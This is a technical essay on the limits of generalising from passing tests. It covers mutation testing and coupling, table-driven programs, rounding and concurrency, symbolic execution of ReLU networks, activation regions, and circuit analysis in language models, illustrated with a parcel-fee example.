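The tester who extended one passing result at 12 kg to the whole middle path assumed that at most one number in the formula was wrong. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) based a testing method on a similar assumption, that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct". This became known as the competent programmer hypothesis.

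In their method, mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. For each mutant, the tester looks for a test on which its output differs from the original's. One mutant of the parcel program has w ≥ 20 where the original has w > 20, so their outputs differ only at 20 kg. A tester who tries that weight sees the original return 34, checks the price list and finds the fault, even if nobody had suspected that line.

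Each mutant contains one change, but a real fault may involve several. Mutation testing therefore also relies on the coupling effect, the idea that tests sensitive enough to detect all the simple faults in a program also detect more complex ones. *Hints on Test Data Selection* treats this as an empirical principle that cannot be proved in general.

Budd and colleagues give an example of coupling in a statistical routine that sorts measurements into intervals. Researchers had planted a fault in one line, so that it used the upper limit of the measurements as the number of intervals. A mutant changes a different line, so that it compares a measurement with the constant 1 instead of the upper limit. To distinguish this mutant from the original, the tester needs data with an upper limit below 1. On such data, the planted fault sets the number of intervals to zero or less, so the routine tries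 to write outside its table, and the tester discovers the fault while looking for a test against an unrelated mutant.

Budd and colleagues proved that the coupling effect holds for decision tables. A decision table is a set of rules. Each rule specifies the actions to take for certain answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, and may ignore some of the questions. Each mutant makes one rule depend on one question that it ignored before. With n questions and m rules, there are at most 2nm mutants. Tests that distinguish a table from all its mutants also distinguish it from every table that has the same questions and actions but behaves differently. The proof requires each rule to have its own set of actions, so that the output shows which rule applied.

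The coupling effect can fail completely if rules in a decision table share actions. Budd and colleagues describe two such tables, each with four questions. The first prescribes an action when the answers to questions 1 and 3 agree, and the second prescribes it when the answers to questions 2 and 4 agree. Eight tests expose every mutant of the first table, but the second table passes all eight. On each of the other eight possible inputs, the two tables give opposite results.

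Faults can also cancel each other out. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce call this fault masking in *The Theory of Composite Faults*. The wrong formula w + 6 comes from replacing 4 with 11 and 2 with 1 in 4 + 2(w − 5). A test at 12 kg detects either change alone but misses the two together.

### Evidence on real faults

*A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) reviews conflicting evidence on whether real faults are small. One early study of a single project classed about 20% of its faults as simple, and another classed about 85% as simple. A later study of more than 4,000 open-source projects found that most faulty versions differed considerably from the corrected ones. Stein and colleagues object that about 40% of reported bugs are actually requests for improvements or other changes, and that counting changed words exaggerates the differences.

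For their own test, they took 397 real bugs from five Java projects and searched for a chain of mutations that would turn each corrected file back into the faulty one. With the 11 standard mutations of a popular tool, they succeeded for 14 of the 471 changed files. Adding five more kinds of mutation raised this to 27 and let them recreate part of the change in another 333. The main obstacle was that many of the faulty versions contained extra method calls or whole blocks of code, and a general tool has no way to determine which ones to insert.

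Stein and colleagues estimated from the partial results that four or fewer mutations would recreate 40% of the bugs, and 20 or fewer would recreate 80%. They think this supports the hypothesis, but say that a strict reading would force them to conclude the opposite. Even on their reading, many faults are too large for the tester at 12 kg to rule out, because the wrong formula w + 6 is only two changes away from the right one. Trusting a handful of tests therefore depends heavily on the coupling effect.

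The evidence for coupling is better. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. The coupling effect held for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would need new or stronger kinds of mutation for the effect to hold, and the remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants at all. Test sets that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after they allowed for how much code the tests executed.

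Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, mutated only the lines that programmers had changed to fix a fault. They used a stricter standard, counting a mutant as strongly coupled if it made exactly the same tests fail for the same reasons. Of 144 faults, 51% had at least one such mutant, but only 9.9% of the 32,002 mutants qualified. A single mutant is therefore a poor substitute for a real fault, so the method depends on producing many. Language models can write more realistic mutants. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024), 52.0% of the mutants from the best language-model system shared test failures with the corresponding real bug, compared with 23.5% for PIT, a conventional tool.

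Language models now also write programs. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that the models' bugs often resemble common human errors, because the models learned from human code that contained mistakes. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), seven models completed passages of code where programmers had made mistakes, and 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones.

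But *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that generated code, though simpler and more repetitive than human code, contained more unused constructs and more high-risk security vulnerabilities. According to *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026), an earlier study listed ten bug patterns that set generated code apart from human code. Most of this evidence concerns models much weaker than today's. Whether the author is human matters less to a tester than whether somebody has studied the mistakes that such an author makes.

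### Programs that keep their behavior in data

The shared-mechanism argument is weak when a program looks up its answers. Suppose the carrier numbers its foreign destinations from 1 to 1,000 and stores a fee for each in a table T. The whole program is "return T[d]", where d is the destination's number. Every destination follows the same path, so one test achieves statement, branch and path coverage.

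If one of the thousand entries is wrong, and the tester draws k destinations at random with repeats allowed, the chance of finding the wrong entry is

1 − (999/1000)^k.

| Random tests | Chance of finding the wrong entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 4,603 | 99.0% |

A tester who tries k different destinations finds the fault with probability k/1000, and can be certain of finding it only by testing all thousand.

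King points out that if a program's control flow doesn't depend on its input, one symbolic run is enough to check every execution. Here that run returns T[d], which is correct, but the tester still has to compare all thousand entries with the price list. If the executor splits the run by destination, it gets a thousand classes with one input each. The path function has no short form because no fee in the table can be derived from any other.

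A programmer can also remove the branches from an ordinary program without changing what it does. The parcel fee can be written as

f = 4 + 2(w − 5)·[w > 5] + 10·[w > 20],

where a bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If the machine computes the brackets without branching, this version has one path, and it still undercharges the 20 kg parcel. Some compilers for real-time systems deliberately generate code with a single path, because its running time is easier to predict. A shared path is therefore informative only if the program uses branches to separate the cases that it treats differently.

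The division bug in Intel's Pentium processor came from a faulty lookup table that the chip used to compute quotients. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a mathematical mistake in the table's definition left out 16 entries, five of which could cause wrong results. Microprocessor Report (1994) puts the share of number pairs affected at 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in 9 billion. A tester dividing random pairs would need about 6 billion divisions for an even chance of seeing an error. Some users had a much higher risk. Among divisions of small whole numbers reduced by a millionth, about one in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million.

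Larger programs combine tables with a short piece of general code. Wang and colleagues describe libpcap, a library for filtering network traffic, which has to split a user's filter expression into words. A short loop reads each character and looks up the next state in 42 KiB of tool-generated tables. Tests soon cover every line of the loop, but most of the behavior lies in the 1,780 states that the tables encode. Concolic execution helps little because it cannot turn the chain of lookups into a condition on the input.

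Wang and colleagues therefore record which stored data each test uses, as well as which code it runs. They call this data coverage. Adding it to libFuzzer, a widely used fuzzing tool, raised libFuzzer from ninth to first place among 12 tools in Google's benchmark. It also exposed 28 previously unknown bugs in programs that Google had already been fuzzing continuously. Many filter expressions use the same table entries, so a test of one can still be informative about another. For the carrier's foreign fees, full data coverage means testing every destination.

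In an interpreter, the stored data are a program. Suppose the carrier keeps its parcel rules in a file, and a general loop reads each rule and applies it. A tester who looks only at the loop's code can't see a mistake in the file. But the rules have a fixed meaning, so the tester can trace the path through the rules instead of the path through the loop. Chef does this for Python by recording which instruction of the Python program the interpreter is executing. On 11 libraries in Python and Lua (another interpreted language), it generated up to 1,000 times as many tests as ordinary symbolic execution of the interpreter. A plain table of fees is not a program, so the tester has no path through it to trace and can't recover large classes of inputs this way.

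### Rounding

The rounding that can mislead a symbolic executor when it simplifies a formula can also mislead a tester who wants to determine a path function from a few tests. Suppose a program computes

(x + 1)² − x² − 2x

in double precision, the usual format for decimal numbers, which keeps about 16 significant digits. By algebra the result is always 1, and the program does return 1 for x = 1, 2 and 3. Three tests determine a polynomial of degree 2, so the tester might conclude that it returns 1 for every x. But for x = 1,000,000,000 the square of x + 1 has 19 digits, the machine drops the final 1, and the program returns 0. All four inputs follow the same path.

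The conclusion fails because the machine rounds after each step, so the function it computes is no longer a polynomial. Testers often allow for rounding by accepting outputs within a small tolerance. At 5.1 kg, for instance, the parcel program in double precision returns 4.199999999999999 instead of 4.2. A tolerance is enough where errors stay small, but it would not help in the example above, where the subtraction removes all the correct digits.

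Rounding can also send an input down the wrong path. If a program adds the weights of ten 0.1 kg items one at a time, the total w in double precision is 0.9999999999999999 kg. A condition such as w ≥ 1 is then false, although a single 1 kg item would satisfy it.

### Several paths for one input

In concurrent programs, which do several things at once, even a single input can follow different paths on different runs. Suppose two tills add fees to a shared daily total. Each till reads the total, adds its fee and writes the result back. If the total is 100 and the fees are 4 and 18, the new total should be 122. But if both tills read 100 before either writes, the total ends up as 104 or 118, depending on which till writes last.

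The three steps of one till can interleave with the three steps of the other in 20 orders. Only the two orders in which one till finishes before the other starts give the right total, 122. Each till takes a tiny fraction of a second, so in practice they rarely overlap, and a test will almost always pass. But a pass doesn't guarantee the right total on the next run, even with the same two fees.

In principle, the tester can treat the order of the steps as part of the input, so that each combination of fees and order has exactly one path. But testers usually can't choose the order, and the number of orders grows quickly. Two tills with ten steps each have 184,756 possible orders. Programs that read the clock or use a random-number generator cause similar trouble. Just and colleagues found that automatically generated tests sometimes failed for this reason, which made them unsuitable for the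 study.

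## Path conditions of small ReLU networks

If a network's only activation function is the ReLU, the comparison with an ordinary program is exact. Each unit works like an if-statement with two outcomes, on and off, so an activation pattern is a path. The inequalities that determine which units are on or off form the path condition, and the activation region is the path domain. For any one pattern, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its path function is affine (linear plus a constant).

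### The parcel fee as a network

Suppose the carrier replaces its program with the network

N(w) = 4 + 2·ReLU(w − 5) + 10·ReLU(w − 20) − 10·ReLU(w − 21).

It has three units in one hidden layer, a layer between the input and the output. Written as code, it is

```
f = 4
if w > 5:    f = f + 2(w - 5)
if w > 20:   f = f + 10(w - 20)
if w > 21:   f = f - 10(w - 21)
return f
```

Three branches would allow 2³ = 8 patterns, but a parcel above 21 kg is also above 20 kg and 5 kg, so only four can occur.

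| Unit at 5 kg | Unit at 20 kg | Unit at 21 kg | Path condition | Path function | Required fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | w ≤ 5 | 4 | 4 |
| on | off | off | 5 < w ≤ 20 | 2w − 6 | 2w − 6, but 44 at 20 kg |
| on | on | off | 20 < w ≤ 21 | 12w − 206 | 2w + 4 |
| on | on | on | w > 21 | 2w + 4 | 2w + 4 |

The region from 20 to 21 kg matches no rule in the carrier's specification. It exists because the specified fee jumps by 10 at 20 kg, but the output of a ReLU network is continuous, so the network's fee rises to the higher level over one kilogram. At 20.5 kg the network gives 40, while the program and the specification both give 45. Its fee is too low for every parcel from 20 kg up to, but not including, 21 kg. A 21 kg parcel follows the same faulty path but gets the correct fee of 46, so a tester who chose it to represent the region would see a coincidental pass.

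The tests at 3, 12 and 30 kg all pass, as they did for the program. A boundary test at 20 kg fails, but someone who had seen the program's fault might assume that 20 kg is again the only wrong weight. The table shows that the network is wrong over a whole interval. A tester who has the table can compare formulas, as in partition analysis, and prove that the network is right at every weight below 20 kg and from 21 kg upwards.

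If the carrier's scales read in steps of 10 grams, a network with a steeper climb, between 19.99 and 20 kg, gives the right fee for every weight the scales can show. But it needs multipliers of 1,000 where N has 10.

Training seldom produces a network as small as N. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers to copy one-input functions made of a given number of straight pieces. For four pieces, the number N has, their proven lower bound allows as few as two units. The smallest network that came within 0.02 of the target everywhere in all three attempts had 108 units. For 24 or 32 pieces, no network of up to 192 units succeeded. A trained fee network would therefore probably have many more units than N, and most of them would switch at weights that correspond to nothing in the price list.

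### The formal version

Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, write out symbolic execution for ReLU networks as a set of rules. The executor keeps the part of the network that it still has to run, the affine function α that it has built up so far, and the path condition π. At the start, α returns the input unchanged and π is "true". Three rules then cover every step:

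- When a layer multiplies and adds, the executor combines that operation with α and leaves π alone.
- When unit i is on, the executor leaves α alone and adds to π the condition that the i-th component of α(x) is at least 0.
- When unit i is off, the executor sets the i-th component of α to zero and adds the opposite condition to π.

Their running example is the function |x − y|, which a network can compute with two units as ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x). If the first unit is on and the second off, the path conditions are x − y ≥ 0 and y − x < 0, which together mean x > y, and the path function is x − y. If the first is off and the second on, then y > x and the path function is y − x. Both units are on only if x = y, where the output is 0, and they cannot both be off.

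Schlüter and colleagues prove that the path conditions divide the input space into polyhedra, and that the symbolic result equals the network's output for every input. This is the same guarantee that King's method gives for programs, and two of the difficulties with programs disappear. A feedforward network (one that passes each input through its layers once) has no loops, so the execution tree is finite. Its conditions are all linear inequalities, however deep the network, because one affine function applied to another is again affine. With two hidden layers, for example, the output on one pattern is

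N(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where the tables D₁ and D₂ have a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. The borders are more complicated than in the parcel network, because the inequality for a unit in the second layer depends on D₁. Its border is straight inside each region of the first layer and can bend where it meets the border of an earlier unit.

The execution produces a decision tree with linear conditions at its branches and affine functions at its leaves. Such trees can also represent functions with jumps, so the parcel program can be written as one. Schlüter and colleagues show how to subtract one tree from another. Subtracting N from the parcel program gives 210 − 10w between 20 and 21 kg and 0 at every other weight, so a tester learns exactly where the two disagree and by how much. In the worst case, though, the tree grows exponentially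 with the size of the network.

### Two systems from 2018

Two research groups applied symbolic execution to image classifiers in 2018. The networks were tiny by today's standards, so the work is mainly of historical interest, but it shows what a solver can do with a network's path condition.

*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepCheck, a tool that translates a network into a program with one if-statement per unit. The paper's network classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. It has four layers of ten units after the input. The last layer has one output for each digit, and the label is the digit with the largest output. The network labeled 92% of the images correctly.

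DeepCheck runs an image through the program and records its path condition. It then replaces one pixel by a symbol, keeps the other 783 at their actual values, and gives the solver Z3 three requirements:

1. The path condition still holds.
2. The output for some other digit is now the largest.
3. The pixel's value stays within the permitted range.

If Z3 finds a value, the resulting image differs from the original in one pixel, follows the same path and gets a different label.

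Gopinath and colleagues tried this on ten images, one of each digit, and succeeded with all ten. The images of 2, 3 and 6 each had one vulnerable pixel, while the image of 7 had 47. Turning one pixel of the 3 black made the network read it as an 8. To search for pairs of pixels, they ranked each pixel by its coefficient in the path function multiplied by its value. The top 39 pixels form 741 pairs, of which between 48 and 651 changed the label, depending on the image. The image of 3 had 93 such pairs, and 55 of them contained no pixel that could change the label alone.

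The original and altered images therefore share a path and a path function, yet the network classifies one correctly and the other incorrectly, much as the parcel program gives the right result at 12 kg and the wrong one at 20 kg. The border between "3" and "8" runs through their activation region. A weaker conclusion still holds for images that share a region. If the network classifies two of them as a 3, it must also classify every image on the straight line between them as a 3, because within a region the condition that the output for 3 is the largest is a set of linear inequalities.

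Nobody has a formula for what counts as a 3, so a tester can't compare the path function with a specification. The altered image counts as a failure because people assume that changing one or two pixels doesn't change the digit.

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses path conditions to reach new paths. One aim of its tool, DeepConcolic, is neuron coverage, which requires every unit to be on in at least one test. For a unit that has been off in every test so far, the tool picks the existing test that comes closest to switching it on. Ignoring the units after the chosen one, it then requires a new input to switch that unit on while leaving every unit in the earlier layers in the same state as in the existing test. These conditions are linear, so a linear-programming solver can find the nearest input that satisfies them or establish that none exists.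 The test fails if the network's label for the new input differs from the known label of the nearest labelled image.

Starting from a single image, DeepConcolic switched on 97.6% of the units in an MNIST network and 85.0% in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. An earlier tool, DeepXplore, reached at most 82.7% and 83.3%, though it finished in seconds. About 14% of the MNIST inputs that DeepConcolic generated in this way changed the network's label, in some cases with no pixel altered by more than 1/255 of its range. The share for CIFAR-10 was under 1%.

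Tests can achieve high neuron coverage while visiting few regions. In the parcel network, a 30 kg parcel switches on all three units, so one test achieves full neuron coverage. That test passes, but it tests no weight between 20 and 21 kg. Sun and colleagues considered it infeasible to test every pattern, and wrote that verification with constraint solvers was limited to networks of a few hundred units.

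### What exact analysis can handle

Listing every region is still practical only for small networks. The usual procedure starts in one region, crosses each of its borders, and repeats the process from every new region until it finds no more. In the parcel network, a search that starts at 12 kg crosses the borders at 5 and 20 kg, then the one at 21 kg, and stops. Qi and colleagues used this procedure in 2026 to count regions exactly on networks with at most 96 units and two or three inputs. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, write that computing all the regions exactly is intractable for most networks.

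Faster computers alone are unlikely to remove this limit. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) examined how hard it is to count a network's regions. With one hidden layer, an efficient method can decide whether there is more than one region, but counting them exactly is #P-hard. This means that no efficient method for counting them exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard, and under common assumptions no efficient method can estimate the number to within an exponential factor. These results concern the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to analyze.

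To show that all images close to a given one get the same label, a verifier only has to check the regions those images fall in, rather than every region. Other methods replace the network's exact function with simpler bounds that enclose it. According to Sun and colleagues, such methods can raise false alarms, because the bounds may allow outputs that the network never produces.

### How many regions trained networks have

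For a network with one hidden layer, a classical formula gives the number of regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, state it for n units and d inputs, with borders in general position (as random ones almost always are):

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n units. The parcel network has n = 3 and d = 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum is 2ⁿ, so every conceivable pattern occurs for some input. A layer of 100 units that reads 784 pixels would then have 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰, counting every real number as a possible pixel value.

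The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, recall a construction by Matus Telgarsky in which 3k + 4 units produce a sawtooth with 2ᵏ teeth, so 34 units can produce 1,024 teeth. When they added a little random noise to the weights, most of the teeth vanished. Ordinary networks have far fewer regions than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick expect at most about n^d/d! regions in a network with random weights, however its n units are arranged in layers.

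For 96 units and two inputs, this estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608. They trained such a network, with three layers of 32 units, to memorize random labels for random points, which more regions should make easier. The number of regions rose, but never by more than a small factor.

Qi and colleagues trained networks of the same shape on the same kind of task and counted only the regions inside the square that contained the data. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

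| Training points | Regions before training | Regions after 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 4,229 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 |

The network had failed to learn the labels, and its regions were large because it did not distinguish the points. The 10,000 points fell into 41 regions, an average of over 200 per region, so a tester could cover many inputs with one result, but only for a network that had not learned its task.

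Adding an input, and so counting inside a cube, raised the number of regions before training from about 1,150 to 12,657. For images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs, nobody can count all the regions directly, so researchers count them along a line. On a line through an MNIST image and the origin, Hanin and Rolnick found about as many regions as the network had units, both before and after training. For three layers of 32 units, that is about 96 regions, while Qi and colleagues prove an upper bound of 33³ = 35,937.

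### How large the regions are

The distance from an input x to the nearest border has an exact formula. It is the smallest value, over all units, of

|z(x) − b| / ‖∇z(x)‖,

where z(x) − b is the number that the unit compares with zero and ∇z(x) measures how fast z changes as the input moves. In the parcel network all three gradients are 1, so for a 12 kg parcel the distances are 7, 8 and 9 kg, and the nearest border is at 5 kg.

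In trained MNIST networks, Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance from an input to the nearest border of its region stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For 192 units, that is 0.002 to 0.008, about the size of a single step in an 8-bit image (0.004 if pixel values run from 0 to 1). A region can extend much further in other directions, however, and DeepCheck could alter a pixel enough to change the label without leaving the region.

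A region can also have many neighbors. Gaines and Bi prove that the average number is at most 2d for a network with d inputs, regardless of its width and depth, and that it approaches 2d as the network grows. For the parcel network, the upper bound is 2 and the average is 1.5, because the two end regions have one neighbor each. For a large network with 784 input pixels, the average is close to 1,568. A tester who has analyzed the region around one image would need about 1,500 more analyses to cover the adjacent regions too, each with its own path function.

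### How often two real inputs share a region

Small regions would matter less if real inputs clustered in a few of them. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, tested this on networks trained to classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. If n images fall into m different regions, they define the redundancy ratio as

(n − m)/n.

The ratio is 0 if every image is in a different region and close to 1 if nearly all the images are in a few regions. It was almost 0 for nine networks of standard designs.

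This ratio limits the chance that an untested image shares a region with a tested one. A region with k ≥ 2 images adds k − 1 to n − m, and k is at most 2(k − 1), so the share of images that have another image in their region is at most twice the ratio. If the ratio were 0.1%, at most 0.2% of the images would share a region with another one, and a new image from the same source would have at most roughly a 0.2% chance of landing in the region of a tested image.

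A proof about one region therefore says little about untested images. The tester can read the path function from the weights and use it to prove that the label stays the same throughout part of the region. But that part very probably contains no image that anyone will ever submit, apart from the tested one. Even after 10,000 such proofs, the next image will probably fall in a region that none of them covers.

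Two regions can have the same path function, so a network may compute fewer distinct functions than it has activation patterns. For instance, if all the units in a layer are off, the pattern in earlier layers doesn't affect the output. Stargalla and colleagues give a network with two inputs that has seven activation regions but only three different functions. However, Hanin and Rolnick prove that for almost all weights, most activation regions have a function that no other region shares, so merging regions with the same function would usually reduce their number only slightly.

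Inputs do share regions in two situations, but neither helps a tester much. The first is when the network is very narrow: a single layer of three units has at most eight patterns, so thousands of images must share them. He and colleagues found a ratio near 1 for their narrowest MNIST networks, and it fell to almost 0 as they added units. The second is when the inputs are random noise. Networks trained on MNIST with a single hidden layer of 40 to 60 units had a ratio above 0.8 on such inputs. He and colleagues suggest that training shrinks the regions around the data and leaves distant ones mostly unchanged. A tester would then find large regions mainly where no real input falls.

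Images of the same digit tend to have similar activation patterns, though almost never identical ones. Using five networks trained on MNIST, He and colleagues gave each image the most common label among the known images with the closest patterns. This label was correct for 98.6% to 99.5% of the images. But two images are guaranteed to share a path function only if their patterns are identical. If even one unit differs, the network may apply a different function.

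## Which features of modern neural networks block the argument

A ReLU network at least has a well-defined activation pattern, but most current language models do not. They also lack the other features that made it easy to extend a test result from 12 kg to 13 kg: large classes of inputs, short formulas, a matching specification, and an author whose mistakes are probably small and familiar.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Each layer of the network has an attention step, which updates each token's list with information from the lists of earlier tokens, and a feedforward step, in which units like those in the parcel network process each list separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software that runs the model uses the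 logits to choose the next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

### One path for every prompt

Language models rarely use ReLU units now. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, lists the activation functions of three open model families: SwiGLU in Llama 3, GELU in Gemma 3 and Swish in Qwen 3. All three are smooth. Swish, for example, is

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x),

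where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises gradually from 0 to 1. A ReLU multiplies its input by either 0 or 1, whereas Swish multiplies it by something in between, so there is no point at which the unit switches on. With Swish in place of ReLU, the parcel network becomes

M(w) = 4 + 2·Swish(w − 5) + 10·Swish(w − 20) − 10·Swish(w − 21).

It charges 17.97 for 12 kg and 3.52 for 3 kg. Training would adjust the numbers to bring these fees closer to 18 and 4, but would not restore the borders at 5, 20 and 21 kg, because one formula would still cover every weight.

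Attention has no branches either. Suppose a token can draw on two earlier tokens, which have the scores s₁ and s₂ and carry the values v₁ and v₂. The softmax function turns the scores into proportions, and the token receives

(e^(s₁)·v₁ + e^(s₂)·v₂) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)).

With scores of 3 and 0, softmax produces a mixture of 95.3% v₁ and 4.7% v₂. It gives every value a nonzero weight, whereas an if-statement would have selected v₁ alone. The remaining operation, normalization, divides each list by a measure of its size, which also involves no branching.

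A dense model, one that runs all its components on every prompt, therefore computes the logits with the same operations in the same order for all prompts with the same number of tokens. All prompts of 100 tokens follow one path by the definition that worked for the parcel program. King's remark that a single symbolic execution then covers every run is still true, but the path function it returns is the whole network. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is a formula with about 8 billion constants.

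The shared-mechanism argument fails here for the same reason as in the program that looked up 1,000 foreign fees in a table. The same mechanism handles any two prompts of equal length, so the argument would imply that one correct answer makes the answers to all other prompts of that length correct. A tester could check each table entry separately, but in a dense model a single prompt uses every weight except the stored lists for vocabulary tokens that the prompt doesn't contain. One test therefore achieves almost full data coverage, but the tester learns almost nothing about other prompts.

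Branches do appear when the model writes a whole answer, because the software chooses a token at each step and the choice affects everything that follows. If it always takes the token with the highest logit, the path condition for an answer is that each of its tokens had the highest logit at its step, so two prompts satisfy the same path condition only if they get the same answer, word for word. This is the partition by output that Hamlet and Taylor used in their theorem, and it is just as impractical here, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

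### Parts that take part by degrees

To get classes smaller than "every prompt", a tester has to decide which parts of the network matter for a given prompt, but parts matter by degrees. In the smoothed parcel network, the unit at 20 kg changes the fee for a 12 kg parcel by −0.03, for a 14 kg parcel by −0.15 and for a 17 kg parcel by −1.42. The unit starts to count at about 17 kg if the tester ignores contributions smaller than 1 in size, and at about 14 kg if the cutoff is 0.1. Nothing in the formula favors either cutoff.

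Researchers who study real models also have to pick such cutoffs. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic form of neuron coverage for language models, which counts a unit as activated if its output exceeds a user-defined threshold. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the circuit for a single prompt by removing contributions to an attention weight, largest first, until the weight falls below a chosen value.

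Prompts for the same task can share nearly all of their important parts or almost none, depending on how large the parts are. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions, on models with 2 to 4 billion weights. For each prompt, they kept the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They defined a task's circuit as the parts kept in at least half of its prompts, then measured how much of each prompt's own set of parts it covered. The median was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads (separate attention computations that a layer runs in parallel) and whole feedforward blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual units. Requiring the larger parts to recur in every prompt, instead of at least half, also reduced the average to 38.5%.

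The circuit found for a task also depended on how effects were estimated. Two standard methods, applied to the same task, gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one of those methods, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, and disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. Large parts of a model are evidently too general to be used to identify the task it is doing.

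Single units are no cleaner, because many respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) mention one explanation: a model represents more concepts than it has units, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. They therefore trained a separate network to re-express the units' activity as "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept. This didn't fully solve the problem. They found twelve prompts that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve.

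Several mechanisms can also contribute to one answer at once. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features make numbers of about the right size more likely, while others do the same for numbers ending in 5, because the inputs end in 6 and 9. The sum 16 + 29 needs the same last-digit features but features for a different size range. So the two sums share only part of their mechanism, and a correct answer to 36 + 59 is evidence about only part of how the model computes 16 + 29.

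Finding a single circuit that accounts for two prompts also doesn't show that the model handles them by the same mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. Entity binding asks which object is in which box after a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". They scored a circuit by how much of the full model's performance it reproduced alone, where 1 is all and 0 is none. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, so the tasks seem to rely on different mechanisms. Yet the circuit extracted from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. It had combined parts of both circuits, which was not apparent from its score.

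There is also evidence that models use some of the same components for different prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that some attention heads serve the same task whether the prompt gives examples or instructions, and produce the same outputs in both cases. Franco and colleagues traced a task in which the model has to work out who received something, and found that the circuits for individual prompts formed well-defined clusters. Across languages, the models reused the same components, but the signals that passed between them were often specific to one language. A tester could reasonably expect similar behavior from such sharing, but it isn't guaranteed, because a shared component may receive different information on each prompt.

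### Why a threshold need not produce classes

Sharing a path in the parcel program is transitive because it requires the paths to be identical. If 12 kg shares a path with 13 kg, and 13 kg with 14 kg, then 12 kg shares a path with 14 kg. A relation must be transitive to divide the inputs into classes, and a relation defined by a similarity threshold may not be.

Suppose a tester has found which units matter for three prompts. Prompt A relies on units 1 to 4, prompt B on units 2 to 5 and prompt C on units 3 to 6. The Jaccard index, a common measure of similarity, divides the number of units that two prompts share by the number that at least one of them uses.

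| Prompts | Shared units | Units used by either | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |

If a similarity of at least 0.5 counts as "the same mechanism", A and B have the same mechanism, and so do B and C, but A and C do not. B would then have to share a class with both A and C, even though A and C would have to be in different classes.

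Rai and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. They extracted a separate circuit for questions about each of eight positions in the list of boxes. Circuits for neighboring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, but those for the first and eighth positions overlapped by only 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, each circuit would count as the same as the next, but the first would not count as the same as the eighth.

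They also tested whether a circuit from one version of a task still works on another version, and found that this relation isn't symmetric. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, both circuits transferred, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. The circuit for questions about the first position scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

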